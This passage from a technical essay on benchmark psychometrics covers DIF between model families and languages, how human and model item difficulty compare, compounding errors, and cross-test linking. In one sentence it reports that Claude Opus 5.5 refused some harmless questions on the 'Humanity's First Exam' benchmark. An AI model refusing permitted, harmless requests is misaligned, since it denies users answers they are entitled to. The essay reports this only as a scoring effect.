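The Mantel–Haenszel procedure can miss the second kind. If the two families swap their upper-band results, so that the reference family has 67 right answers and the other has 80, the common odds ratio falls to 1.05 and delta becomes −0.11. The item still strongly favours one family among weak models and the other among strong ones, but the two effects cancel out in the combined figure.

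Logistic regression can detect both kinds. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, write the log-odds of a correct answer as

β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

where θ is ability and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the other. If β₃ is zero, β₂ measures uniform DIF, and multiplying it by 2.35 puts it on the delta scale. A nonzero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. The analyst fits the equation with and without the last two terms and tests whether they improve the fit.

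Whether an item is flagged for DIF can depend on how effect size is judged. One common measure for logistic regression is the increase in a version of R², the share of variation that the equation explains. Cichrová and colleagues describe two published sets of cut-offs for it. An increase of 0.10 is negligible under one set, where moderate DIF starts at 0.13, and large under the other, where large DIF starts at 0.07. A percentage of flagged items is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cut-offs were used.

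All these methods need a way to decide which models have equal ability. Analysts use anchor items, which they assume work the same way for both groups, to put the groups on a common scale. Without a trusted set of anchors, they often start with all the items, remove those that show DIF, match the respondents again on the rest, and repeat, a process called purification.

### Plotting DIF against difficulty

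An analyst can check whether model families diverge between easy and hard items by plotting each item's differential item functioning (DIF) against its difficulty and looking for a slope.

Suppose the Rasch model holds within each of two families of AI models. For family X, every easy item has difficulty −2 and every hard item has difficulty 2. For family Y, the difficulties are −2.4 and 2.4. A model from family X with ability 1 scores 95% on the easy items and 27% on the hard ones. A model from family Y with ability 0.6 also scores 95% on the easy items but only 14% on the hard ones.

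An item-by-item screen would flag no items here. If the analyst sets the common scale so that the differences average zero, each item differs between the families by 0.4 units, a delta of 0.94, which puts every item in category A. The plot would still show a clear slope, with easy items favouring family Y and hard items favouring family X.

This pattern is compatible with a single ability in each family, and the same items are hard for both families. But predicting a model's score on hard items from its score on easy items requires knowing its family.

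DIF that is unrelated to difficulty, and so has no slope, does much less harm, even when it is large. Suppose the differences between the families have a standard deviation of 1 unit, or a delta of 2.35. Over 100 easy and 100 hard items they mostly cancel out, so two models with equal ability on the easy half would typically differ by about 0.14 units on the hard half, or at most 3.5 percentage points. The slope is therefore more informative than the number of flagged items.

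Noise in the difficulty estimates is one of two artefacts that can create a slope. If the analyst estimates difficulty from the reference family's answers, an item that this family failed by bad luck will look hard and also seem to favour the other family. Estimating difficulty from a third set of models avoids this problem.

Guessing can also make hard items seem to favour a weaker family of models. Suppose a model answers exactly one of two items correctly, where the easy item has difficulty −1 and the hard one has difficulty 2. Under the Rasch model, the chance that the correct answer was on the hard item is 4.7%, whatever the model's ability. With four options and random guessing, it is 11% for a model of ability 0 and 19% for a model of ability −1, because more of the weaker model's correct answers are lucky guesses. If one family is weaker on average, its members will tend to have lower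 ability than the other family's members with the same score, especially on a short test, and so will tend to get more of the hard items right than those members do.

### Freedle and the SAT

The best-known dispute about such a slope concerns the SAT, a test for admission to American colleges. In 2003, Roy Freedle, a former ETS researcher, claimed in the *Harvard Educational Review* that the test was biased against African American students. He found that they tended to do worse on easy verbal items, and better on hard ones, than White students with the same total score.

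Freedle's explanation was that easy verbal items use common words, whose meanings and associations vary between communities. Hard items use rarer words, which students mostly learn at school and from books, so their meanings vary less. Freedle proposed an additional score based on the harder half of the items.

Researchers at ETS and the College Board, which owns the SAT, objected to both the analysis and the proposal. They argued that Freedle's data were old and that the method handled unanswered items badly. They also pointed out that many low-scoring students perform close to chance on hard items. A score from those items alone can therefore narrow the gap between groups because it depends more on luck.

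Maria Veronica Santelices and Mark Wilson re-examined the question in 2010, using more recent data and making changes that addressed some of the technical criticisms. They found that verbal items worked differently for African American and White students, as Freedle had claimed, so the pattern is unlikely to be only a product of old data. Their finding doesn't establish Freedle's explanation, since the pattern can have several causes, and it doesn't show that scoring only the hard items would be fairer.

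Freedle's explanation about words and communities has no obvious equivalent for language models, but differences in training data could produce a slope between model families.

### Differences between model families

Paquin and Jain applied the Mantel–Haenszel procedure to MMLU, using 319 Llama models as the reference family and grouping models into ten ability bands. They placed 42.9% of the items in category B or C for Mixtral models, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi.

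These shares are very high compared with those in tests for people. Maeda and Lu examined about 42,000 English and mathematics items for American schools, and only 6% had a gender delta of 1 or more in either direction. Test developers had written those items to avoid such differences, whereas nobody designed MMLU to be neutral between model families.

Shared base models probably contribute too. Models fine-tuned from the same base tend to pass and fail the same items. As a result, many flags may reflect quirks of one or two base models.

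The share of flagged items was 7.2 to 7.5 percentage points higher in STEM than in other subjects. Paquin and Jain found the same excess after purification. Imperfect matching could explain at least part of it. About 78% of MMLU's items are outside STEM, so models matched on overall ability are matched mainly on non-STEM ability. If one family is relatively strong in STEM, its advantage will appear as DIF on STEM items. The two-ability model of MMLU described earlier suggests that such differences exist, though they are small for most models.

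Items can show DIF of this kind without being faulty. Maeda and Lu found that many of the words associated with DIF in school tests came from minor topics that the tests covered by design. Deleting every such item would remove part of what the tests are supposed to measure.

### Close rankings between families

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much family DIF affects rankings on five benchmarks. They split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. They used models from one half to identify the items with the least DIF between five families, then ranked models from the other half on those items.

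They grouped the items by subject or task and by quarter of the difficulty range, then kept the half of each group with the least DIF. They weighted the kept items so that each group counted as much as in the full benchmark. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of items with the same composition.

The overall rankings barely changed: 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between models from different families were reversed. The next table covers only pairs from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other.

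| Benchmark | Pairs reversed with low-DIF items | Pairs reversed with random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the benchmarks, choosing low-DIF items reversed many more close pairs than choosing items at random. Part of this effect was unrelated to model families, because close pairs within a family also reversed about ten percentage points more often than with random items. The additional effect between families was 6.7 to 18 points. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, showed no excess reversals.

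The selection preserved the mix of difficulties, so a different balance of easy and hard items can't explain these reversals, and the reversals don't show whether DIF rises or falls with item difficulty. They do show that a one-point lead on a benchmark may depend on which items its designers happened to include.

The patterns of DIF were partly reproducible. Family effects estimated separately from the two halves of the accounts had median correlations between 0.31 and 0.59, depending on the benchmark. The patterns are therefore not pure noise, but they could still reflect peculiarities of individual base models, because different accounts often upload descendants of the same base model. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. Zheng and Yang also had two language models label content features in 250 pairs of high-DIF and comparison items, and no feature reliably distinguished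 the two groups.

### Differences between generations and languages

An item's difficulty can also change from one generation of models to the next. Paquin and Jain's difficulty estimates from early and recent models correlated at 0.83. Random error in the estimates would have limited the correlation to 0.97 even if the items' difficulties had not changed, and correcting for this error gives a correlation of about 0.86.

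The correlation of 0.86 is strong, but many items could still have changed in relative difficulty. If difficulties had the same spread in both generations, the typical item would have shifted by about half a standard deviation relative to the others. If an analyst split the items at the median in each generation, about 81% would fall in the same half both times, assuming normally distributed difficulties. A split based on early models is therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide to which items are hard for recent models.

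In a November 2026 study, Dhar and colleagues looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between languages. They treated each translation of a test as a group and had the same models answer every version. They used 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. As anchors, they chose the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages, then tested whether each remaining item was easier or harder than its English version.

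On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions shifted significantly. The MMLU share ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the items that shifted significantly did so by an average equivalent to about 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

The percentages exclude the anchor items. In mathematics, Dhar and colleagues tested 187 of the 250 problems and found that 48.3% of those shifted. That is about 90 problems, or 36% of the whole set if none of the anchors shifted. Because the anchors are the most stable items, the remaining items are less stable than average.

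STEM questions had the highest rate of DIF in MMLU, at 45.1%, even though science questions kept their order of difficulty across languages better than other questions did. If the gaps between easy and hard questions are wide, a question's difficulty can shift a lot without much change in its rank, so a set of questions can have a high rate of DIF and still have strongly correlated difficulty rankings.

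### When most items differ

DIF methods work best when most items are sound and only a few are suspect. In Paquin and Jain's analysis, only 4,714 MMLU items, or 34%, fell in category A (negligible DIF) for all three families. With so many items showing DIF, an analyst can't be sure which ones make good anchors.

For example, suppose a test has 100 equally discriminating items. For models of equal ability, 60 of the items are 1 unit harder for family Y than for family X, and the other 40 are equally hard for both. An analyst who matches the models on the whole test will underestimate family Y's ability by about 0.6 units. The 60 items that differ will then seem to disadvantage family Y by only 0.4 units (a delta of −0.94, category A), and the 40 sound items will seem to favour it by 0.6 units (a delta of 1.41, category B).

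Purification makes this worse. The analyst removes the 40 sound items and matches the models on the other 60, so the sound items now show a delta of 2.35 and move to category C. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the answers alone, because they fit equally well whether family Y is more able but disadvantaged on 60 items or less able but favoured on 40.

The two sets of items differ by 1 unit in both descriptions. A wrong anchor set moves every point on the plot up or down by the same amount, so it changes how many items have large DIF but not the slope against difficulty. In the example of families X and Y, matching on the easy items would give every easy item a delta of 0 and every hard item a delta of −1.88. Matching on the hard items would give the easy items a delta of 1.88 and the hard items a delta of 0, so the slope would be the same.

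This protection depends on the items having equal discrimination. If they don't, an error in matching has a larger effect on the items that separate models more sharply. If those are mostly the hard items, for instance, the error alone will create a slope. Analysts should therefore compare items of similar discrimination or estimate the slope within a statistical model that allows for these differences.

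Rather than match models on a single score, Zheng and Yang described each one with 8 to 128 numbers, chosen for how well they predicted hidden answers, and then looked for family differences that remained. This reduces the risk of mistaking an unusual mix of abilities for DIF, though they acknowledge that some differences in ability may remain. But if one family is weaker on hard items, some of the numbers may capture that weakness, and adjusting for them will then remove the difference that a comparison of easy and hard items is meant to find.

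### People and language models

Finding anchors is even harder when the two groups are people and language models. Sühr and colleagues argue that tests built for people lack invariance for language models, so a model's score doesn't mean the same thing as a person's. Psychologists choose a test's items and estimate their properties from the answers of a particular human population. A language model can still get a score on the test, but its answers may not depend on the same trait in the same way.

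Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality questionnaire item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so this trait accounted for about 36% of the variance in the answers. When they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%.

This is weak evidence about ability tests because the item has no right answer and the study compares differences among 470 people with random variation in one model's answers. One person filling in the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the human loading either. A closer test would compare many people with many independently trained models on items that have right answers. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues apply DIF to this kind of comparison in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots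 Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, to help teachers adapt their assessments to chatbots.

The argument for checking invariance holds even though the example is weak. Benchmark designers often label items as easy or hard by school grade or by how many people solve them. If those labels don't apply to language models, a model that passes a high-school exam and fails a graduate one does not necessarily have an ability level between the two.

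## What makes an item hard for people and for models

School grade levels and similar human labels are poor guides to which items language models get wrong. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared such labels with difficulties estimated from models' own answers. They estimated these difficulties by fitting a Rasch model to each of six benchmarks, using Hugging Face leaderboard results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models per benchmark. Their human measures included school grade level, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps in a solution, and the length of the question and answer.

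Most of the rank correlations between human and model difficulty were weaker than 0.3, and some were negative. Noise in the model difficulties can't explain these weak correlations, because a random quarter of the models gave almost the same order of items as the full set (a correlation of at least 0.998). The human measures are less reliable, because a long answer is only an indirect sign that people find a question hard, and third graders may struggle with a third-grade question as much as eighth graders do with an eighth-grade one.

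A postgraduate question about a method of depositing thin films was among the easiest tenth of its benchmark for models, while a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it forward was in the hardest tenth. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got the third-grade question wrong. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest tenth of each benchmark and found no systematic mislabelling, which is the explanation I would suspect first when large models fail such a simple question. In GSM8K, they found five wrong labels among about 130 questions.

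### Comparisons with people's actual results

Data on how many people solve each item allow a fairer comparison. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compares such data from 119,878 exam sittings with the results of 13 models on the same questions. On text-only questions, the rank correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.32 in the first of the two licensing exams and 0.33 in the second.

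Other comparisons give similar figures. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems from the answers of 35 models and compared those estimates with human ratings. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compared people and models on questions about physical events in videos. A positive correlation in the next table means that items harder for people tend to be harder for models too.

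| Items | Measure of difficulty for people | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH, level 5 | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MATH, level 5 | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | Length of the answer | −0.28 |
| Other mathematics problems | Human ratings | 0.34 |
| First German medical exam | Students' results | 0.32 |
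| Second German medical exam | Students' results | 0.33 |
| Physical events in videos | People's results | 0.38 |

The medical figures probably understate the agreement between people and models, because the models made few mistakes. The best model answered 99.6% of the text-only questions in the first exam correctly. If every model solved the same four-fifths of the questions, for example, those questions would all tie for easiest. The rank correlation then couldn't exceed about 0.70, even if people and models agreed perfectly about the rest.

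The hardest questions for students and for models were mostly different. In the first exam, 128 text-only questions were each solved by at most 30% of students, and 93 were each missed by at least two leading models. Only 12 questions were in both groups, but that is about three times the overlap expected by chance, so difficulty for students partly predicts difficulty for models.

A rank correlation of 0.33 between human and model difficulty is too weak to divide a test reliably into easy and hard items. If difficulties are normally distributed, a split at the median would put about 61% of the items in the same half for people and for models, compared with 50% by chance. An "easy half" based on human results would therefore contain many items from the models' hard half. The corresponding agreement between Paquin and Jain's early and recent models was about 81%.

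Models tend to agree more with each other than with people. In the video study, error overlap averaged 0.41 between two models and 0.26 between models and people, on a scale where 1 means identical errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to predict how hard exam questions would be for students. The predictions agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and their correlation with those results averaged 0.28. Difficulties estimated from the models' own right and wrong answers matched the students' results even less well, although a pool of about 20 models gives only rough estimates.

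### Errors on easy problems in earlier models

Human difficulty can be a much better guide to model difficulty when the items all come from one narrow task. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on five benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, they found a simple feature that tracked how hard people expected an item to be, such as the number of carries in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. They converted each feature to a scale from 0 to 100 that gives the percentage of people expected to fail.

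With few exceptions, models' accuracy fell steadily as human difficulty rose. This is consistent with the weaker correlations in the table, because extra carries make a sum harder for both people and models, while the questions in a mixed benchmark differ in many other ways.

Even on the easiest items, however, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard items. These models date from 2020 to 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date.

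Errors on very easy items are a problem for the standard IRT curves, which approach a 100% chance of a correct answer as ability rises. A four-parameter version of IRT gives each item an upper limit below 100%. Kordi and colleagues tried it, but it placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale. Either a low upper limit or a high difficulty can explain the same failures, so the answers alone may not show which is responsible.

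*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each hard problem with an easy one that requires only some of the same steps or knowledge, which avoids the question of whose difficulty to use. In one pair, the easy problem asks how many bedrooms are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. GPT-4 drafted the hard problems, and people checked and corrected them.

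For each model, they estimated the chance of solving each problem and combined the results into a consistency score:

consistency = Σ P(easy) P(hard) / Σ P(hard)

Across mathematics, coding and following instructions, GPT-4 Turbo had an average 92.2% chance of solving the easy problem of a pair, given that it had solved the hard one in a separate attempt. This was the highest average of the models tested.

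A model can have a skill and still score below 100%. Suppose a model multiplies correctly 98% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It solves the bedroom problem on 98% of attempts and the window problem, which needs two multiplications, on 96%. Its consistency score is 98%, although it knows how to solve both problems.

GPT-4 Turbo's mathematics results fit this explanation. Its consistency score was 96.8% and its accuracy on all the easy problems was 96.2%, so success on a hard problem barely changed the chance of success on the easy one. Llama 2 7B's figures were 57.9% and 34.3%, so its success on a hard problem was much better evidence that it could solve the easy one.

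### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent large study of such errors comes from researchers at Google. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built an exam of 544 questions that are easy for people but have caused at least one model to fail. They proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote questions that each test one basic skill, such as counting objects in an image or reordering letters. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, need no expertise and make a model's failure look absurd. This left 321 questions.
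2. They wrote four variants of each question, with different names, details or layouts. Each variant also had to cause a failure, this time in a panel of seven models. They completed 315 such families.
3. Four people answered each original question without calculators, web search or AI. Kelly and colleagues kept the 251 families whose original question at least three of the four had solved.
4. They removed 115 families because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers or other faults.
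5. They dropped one variant from each remaining family, choosing a doubtful one if there was any and otherwise one that models often solved. This left 136 families of four questions.

They then asked each of 18 models every question six times. They calculated both accuracy on a single attempt and the chance that four attempts would all be correct. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its single-attempt score is 83%, but four attempts picked at random from the six are all correct only one-third of the time. The strictest score requires four correct attempts on each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in total.

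| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points to 29.4. About four of those points come from Claude Opus 5.5 refusing to answer some harmless questions, which were scored as failures.

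Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of the underlying capability, because they nearly always solved at least one question in a family on at least one attempt. This is weak evidence, since a model can meet that standard by solving one variant and failing the other three every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose only from 97.8% to 97.9% when one success in four attempts counted as solving a question. Nearly all its errors were therefore on questions it failed on all four attempts, which suggests that it could not solve them. Weaker models failed many questions only some of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score rose from 68.7% to 83.6% under the same rule.

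Different models also tended to fail the same questions. In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and there were few errors on the other three. All four would look about equally easy to a person.

### People's results on the same exam

Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models struggled with different skills. Across 19 subcategories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for models.

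With 19 subcategories, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.85 to −0.25. The comparison also sets human figures for all 315 original questions against model figures for only the 136 that remained after the later checks. However, the five models used in writing the exam showed the same order of broad categories on all 315.

The bigger problem is that the questions had to make a model fail. Suppose models rarely fail at sums unless the numbers are very long, but often miscount a few overlapping mugs. Someone who writes questions to make them fail will choose long sums and simple pictures. People working without a calculator will do worse on the sums than on the pictures, even if ordinary sums and pictures are equally easy for them. This selection could create a negative correlation or make a weak one stronger.

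*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) found a positive correlation between models and children across six cognitive tasks. Within each task, though, the correlations in item difficulty were mostly positive but small. For instance, people found it easier to mentally rotate flat shapes, while models did better with three-dimensional ones.

The selection also means that the exam can't show how often models fail at easy questions in ordinary use. *HumanVQA* (2026), by contrast, includes items from existing image benchmarks. For 518 of its questions, at least 85% of participants answered correctly. All eleven strong models solved 261 of these, and only two of the 518 were missed by nine or more models. If each model had independently failed a random 6% of the questions, about half of the questions would also have had no failures. Questions that are easy for people but hard for nearly all models therefore exist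 but seem to be rare in this set.

*Humanity's First Exam* does not show that people are more reliable than the best models. People answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions in the final exam correctly, but this overstates their accuracy because Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly by those same answers. A person with 90.8% accuracy whose mistakes were independent would answer all four questions in a family correctly only 68% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra answered all four correctly on all four attempts in 92.4% of families. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or on repeated attempts, so there is no direct comparison.

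### Four ways to make an item harder

A question such as "How many moons do Earth and Mars have in total?" (the answer is three) can become harder in several ways, and these do not necessarily affect people and models equally.

| Change | New version of the question |
|---|---|
| Rarer knowledge | How many known moons do the dwarf planets Haumea and Eris have in total? (Also three) |
| Deeper reasoning | Two planets have three moons between them. Each has at least one, and the planet nearer the Sun has fewer. How many does the other have? |
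| More steps | Give the total for each of ten pairs of planets. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong. |
| Closer wrong options | Choose from 2, 3, 4 and 5 instead of 3, 40, 200 and 1,000. |

Rarer knowledge is often a smaller obstacle for a large model than for a person, as the postgraduate question about thin films illustrates. Wrong options that are closer to the right answer can trouble both. One of Kordi and colleagues' examples asks for the smallest sample that gives a poll a margin of error of 2.5 points. The formula gives 1,536.64, so the answer is 1,537, but the ten options also include 1,536. Someone who knows the statistics but drops the decimals instead of rounding will get it wrong.

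In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these sources of difficulty. They defined 18 scales for what a task demands, most for cognitive skills such as logical reasoning or areas of knowledge such as natural science. Each scale runs from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for the most demanding tasks. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

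GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on the scales. On a sample of items, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings that five people agreed on. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success on tasks where no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

Two of the 18 scales describe features that can make a task harder without requiring more skill or knowledge. One is how unusual the task is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one. The other is volume, which depends on how long a competent person needs to read and complete the task. A separate measure, from 0 to 100%, records how hard it is to guess the answer.

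Volume matters because test designers often make items harder by combining several easy ones. An item with ten simple additions that counts as correct only when all ten are right is much harder than one addition but needs no more arithmetic skill. The 2025 paper calls this amalgamation and warns that it leads evaluators to underestimate a model's abilities. I think the item is still useful for measuring how consistently a model can apply a skill, but evaluators should not treat its score as a measure of arithmetic skill.

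These ratings don't change when new models appear, unlike difficulties estimated with IRT. They also helped predict success on individual items, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. However, people wrote the scales and GPT-4o applied them, so the ratings reflect human ideas of what a task requires. Two items with the same ratings could still differ in difficulty for a model because of something the scales leave out.

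Images are one example, since the first version of the scales covers only text. In the first German medical exam, students' error rate was 1.24 times as high on questions with images as on text-only questions. For the three leading proprietary models, the error rate was 7 to 24 times as high. These ratios are large partly because the models made so few errors on text, but two of the three models' error rates also rose by more percentage points than the students' did.

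Computer tasks that are quick for people can also be hard for models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested five models on computer tasks and classed a task as easy if their average score was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3. Of the tasks that would take a person less than half an hour, 11% were easy for the models and 44% were hard. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to the need to read the screen and interact with programs.

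Different kinds of difficulty also respond to different improvements. In *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning time raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training models to reason at length mainly improved skills such as logic and working with quantities. The average score on hard items can therefore rise a lot even if scores on one kind of hard item barely change.

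### How small error rates grow on long items

Suppose a task has n steps and a model performs each one correctly with probability r. If mistakes are independent and a single mistake ruins the result, the model succeeds with probability rⁿ. The next table compares two models whose values of r differ by one percentage point.

| Number of steps | 99% reliable per step | 98% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
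| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |

An evaluator would need about 1,130 one-step items, but only about 25 100-step items, before the expected gap between the two models exceeded its 95% margin of error. Those 25 long items contain 2,500 steps, so they are not more informative per step. But many benchmarks have only a few hundred short items and could easily miss the difference.

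In this example, the hard items measure the same quantity as the easy ones. An evaluator who knew r precisely from the short items could calculate the score on the long ones. However, the relationship between the two scores is strongly curved, so a linear factor analysis of them could produce a difficulty factor.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a model's mistakes can recur on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had a single-attempt accuracy of 97.8%. If its errors had fallen at random over its attempts, it would have scored 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, on the strictest measure, which requires a correct answer on all 16 attempts. It scored 92.4% because it failed the same few questions repeatedly and was almost always right on the others.

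Mistakes on different questions in a family were much closer to independent. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.5% chance of answering one question correctly on all four attempts. If its mistakes on different questions were independent, it would do this for all four questions in a family 90% of the time (0.975⁴), which is near its actual score. For Claude Opus 5.5, the same calculation gives 59%, compared with an actual score of 63%. Small error rates should therefore reduce success more in a long task with varied steps than in one that repeats a step the model has already performed correctly.

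Compounding errors may also explain part of the gap between people and models on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that require many separate looks at an image, such as following a rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. A model that read each crossing correctly 90% of the time would follow a rope through 20 crossings only 12% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues also observed models guessing where a path ended without tracing it, and compounding errors would not explain that failure.

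Models that check their work can avoid much of the compounding of errors. If a model makes a mistake on 2% of its steps but corrects half of them, it is 99% reliable per step and completes 37% of the 100-step tasks instead of 13%. If it corrects nine-tenths of its mistakes, it completes 82%. Long tasks therefore also test how well a model corrects its own errors, an ability that would raise its score on one-step items by less than two points.

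Real benchmarks usually test both knowledge and reliability, and this can make easy and hard items appear to measure different abilities. Suppose model A knows how to answer 95% of the easy one-step items and makes a mistake on 2% of steps. Model B knows how to answer 90% of them and makes a mistake on 1%. Model A leads on the easy items by 93% to 89%. If the hard items are 100-step tasks whose steps both models know how to do, model B leads on those by 37% to 13%.

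Fitting a two-ability model to many such results would correctly show that the easy and hard scores depend on different things. This would not mean that the hard items require deeper reasoning, because every step in them is easy. To find out whether depth matters, an evaluator has to compare items that require different depths of reasoning but about the same number of steps.

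## Scales that join easy and hard tests

The leading language models of 2026 score almost perfectly on tests that the models of 2023 could partly pass, and tests that challenge the newer models would have left the older ones near zero. To compare the two generations, analysts join tests of different difficulty into a chain, in which neighbouring tests share some respondents or some items. Psychometricians call this linking. It places all the models on one scale, even those that never took the same test, but it assumes that all the tests measure the same ability.

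### A chain of three tests

Suppose test A is easy, test B is harder and test C is harder still. Suppose also that the Rasch model holds within each test, and that zero on each test's scale is the average difficulty of its items. Twenty models take both A and B. Their average ability is 2 on A's scale and −1 on B's, so B is 3 units harder than A. Twenty stronger models take both B and C. Their average ability is 1.5 on B's scale and −1 on C's, so C is 2.5 units harder than B.

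C is therefore 5.5 units harder than A, although no model has taken both. A model that solves an average item of C half the time should solve an average item of A 99.6% of the time.

Random errors in the links partly cancel out. If each link has a standard error of 0.2 units, a chain of ten links has a standard error of about 0.63 units. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so a bias of 0.2 units per link would add up to 2 units across the chain.

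A gradual change in what the tests measure is harder to notice. Suppose the three tests draw on two uncorrelated skills, calculation and proof, in different proportions. Model P has 2 units of calculation and none of proof, while model Q has 1 unit of calculation and 2 of proof. The last two columns of the table show each model's ability on each test, ignoring differences in difficulty.

| Test | Weight on calculation | Weight on proof | Model P | Model Q |
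|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.90 | 1.57 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 1.99 |

If both skills vary equally across models, abilities on neighbouring tests correlate at 0.95, but abilities on A and C correlate at only 0.81, and P and Q swap order. If the mix keeps changing at the same rate, the sixth test measures almost only proof and its correlation with A is about zero, even though an analyst who checked each link separately would find 0.95 every time.

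This is the worst case, because every change goes in the same direction. If the changes were unrelated, the correlations would multiply, giving 0.95⁵, or 0.77, across five links. The link correlations alone don't determine which case applies. With two links of 0.95, the correlation between the ends can be anything from 0.81 to 1.

The estimated difficulties also depend on which models link the tests. Models with 1 unit of calculation and none of proof have about 0.15 units less ability on C than on B, while models with 1 unit of each have about 0.14 units more. The estimated gap in difficulty between B and C therefore differs by 0.28 units between the two groups.

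### Mathematics scales across school grades

School testing has long faced this problem in vertical scaling, where test makers put the results of tests for several grades on a common scale, often by giving some of the same items to pupils in neighbouring grades. Strachan, Cho and colleagues (2021) point out in *Using a Projection IRT Method for Vertical Scaling* that most methods rely heavily on assuming that the tests measure a single construct, yet the construct may change from one grade to the next. Psychometricians call this change construct shift. For example, a mathematics scale might begin with arithmetic and end with algebra.

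Value-added models estimate how much a teacher or school has contributed to pupils' progress. *Distorting Value Added* (Martineau, 2006) showed mathematically that construct shift greatly distorts these estimates for most educators. Effective teachers could appear ineffective, and ineffective teachers effective, only because their pupils' achievement lay outside the range that the grade's test measured well. The models could also attribute an earlier teacher's contribution to a later teacher.

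The three-test chain shows how both errors can happen. If a teacher raises pupils' skill at proof by one unit, the teacher gets no credit when the pupils take test A, credit for 0.31 units when they take B, and credit for 0.59 units when they take C. If the pupils take A this year and C two years later, much of the gain is credited to another teacher.

Martineau identified one use of such data that avoids the problem. Schools test the upper grade's content twice, in the grade below and in the grade itself, so the mix of skills is the same both times. The AI equivalent is to give the same hard benchmark to an old model and a new one. This works only if the old model scores far enough above the floor for its score to be informative.

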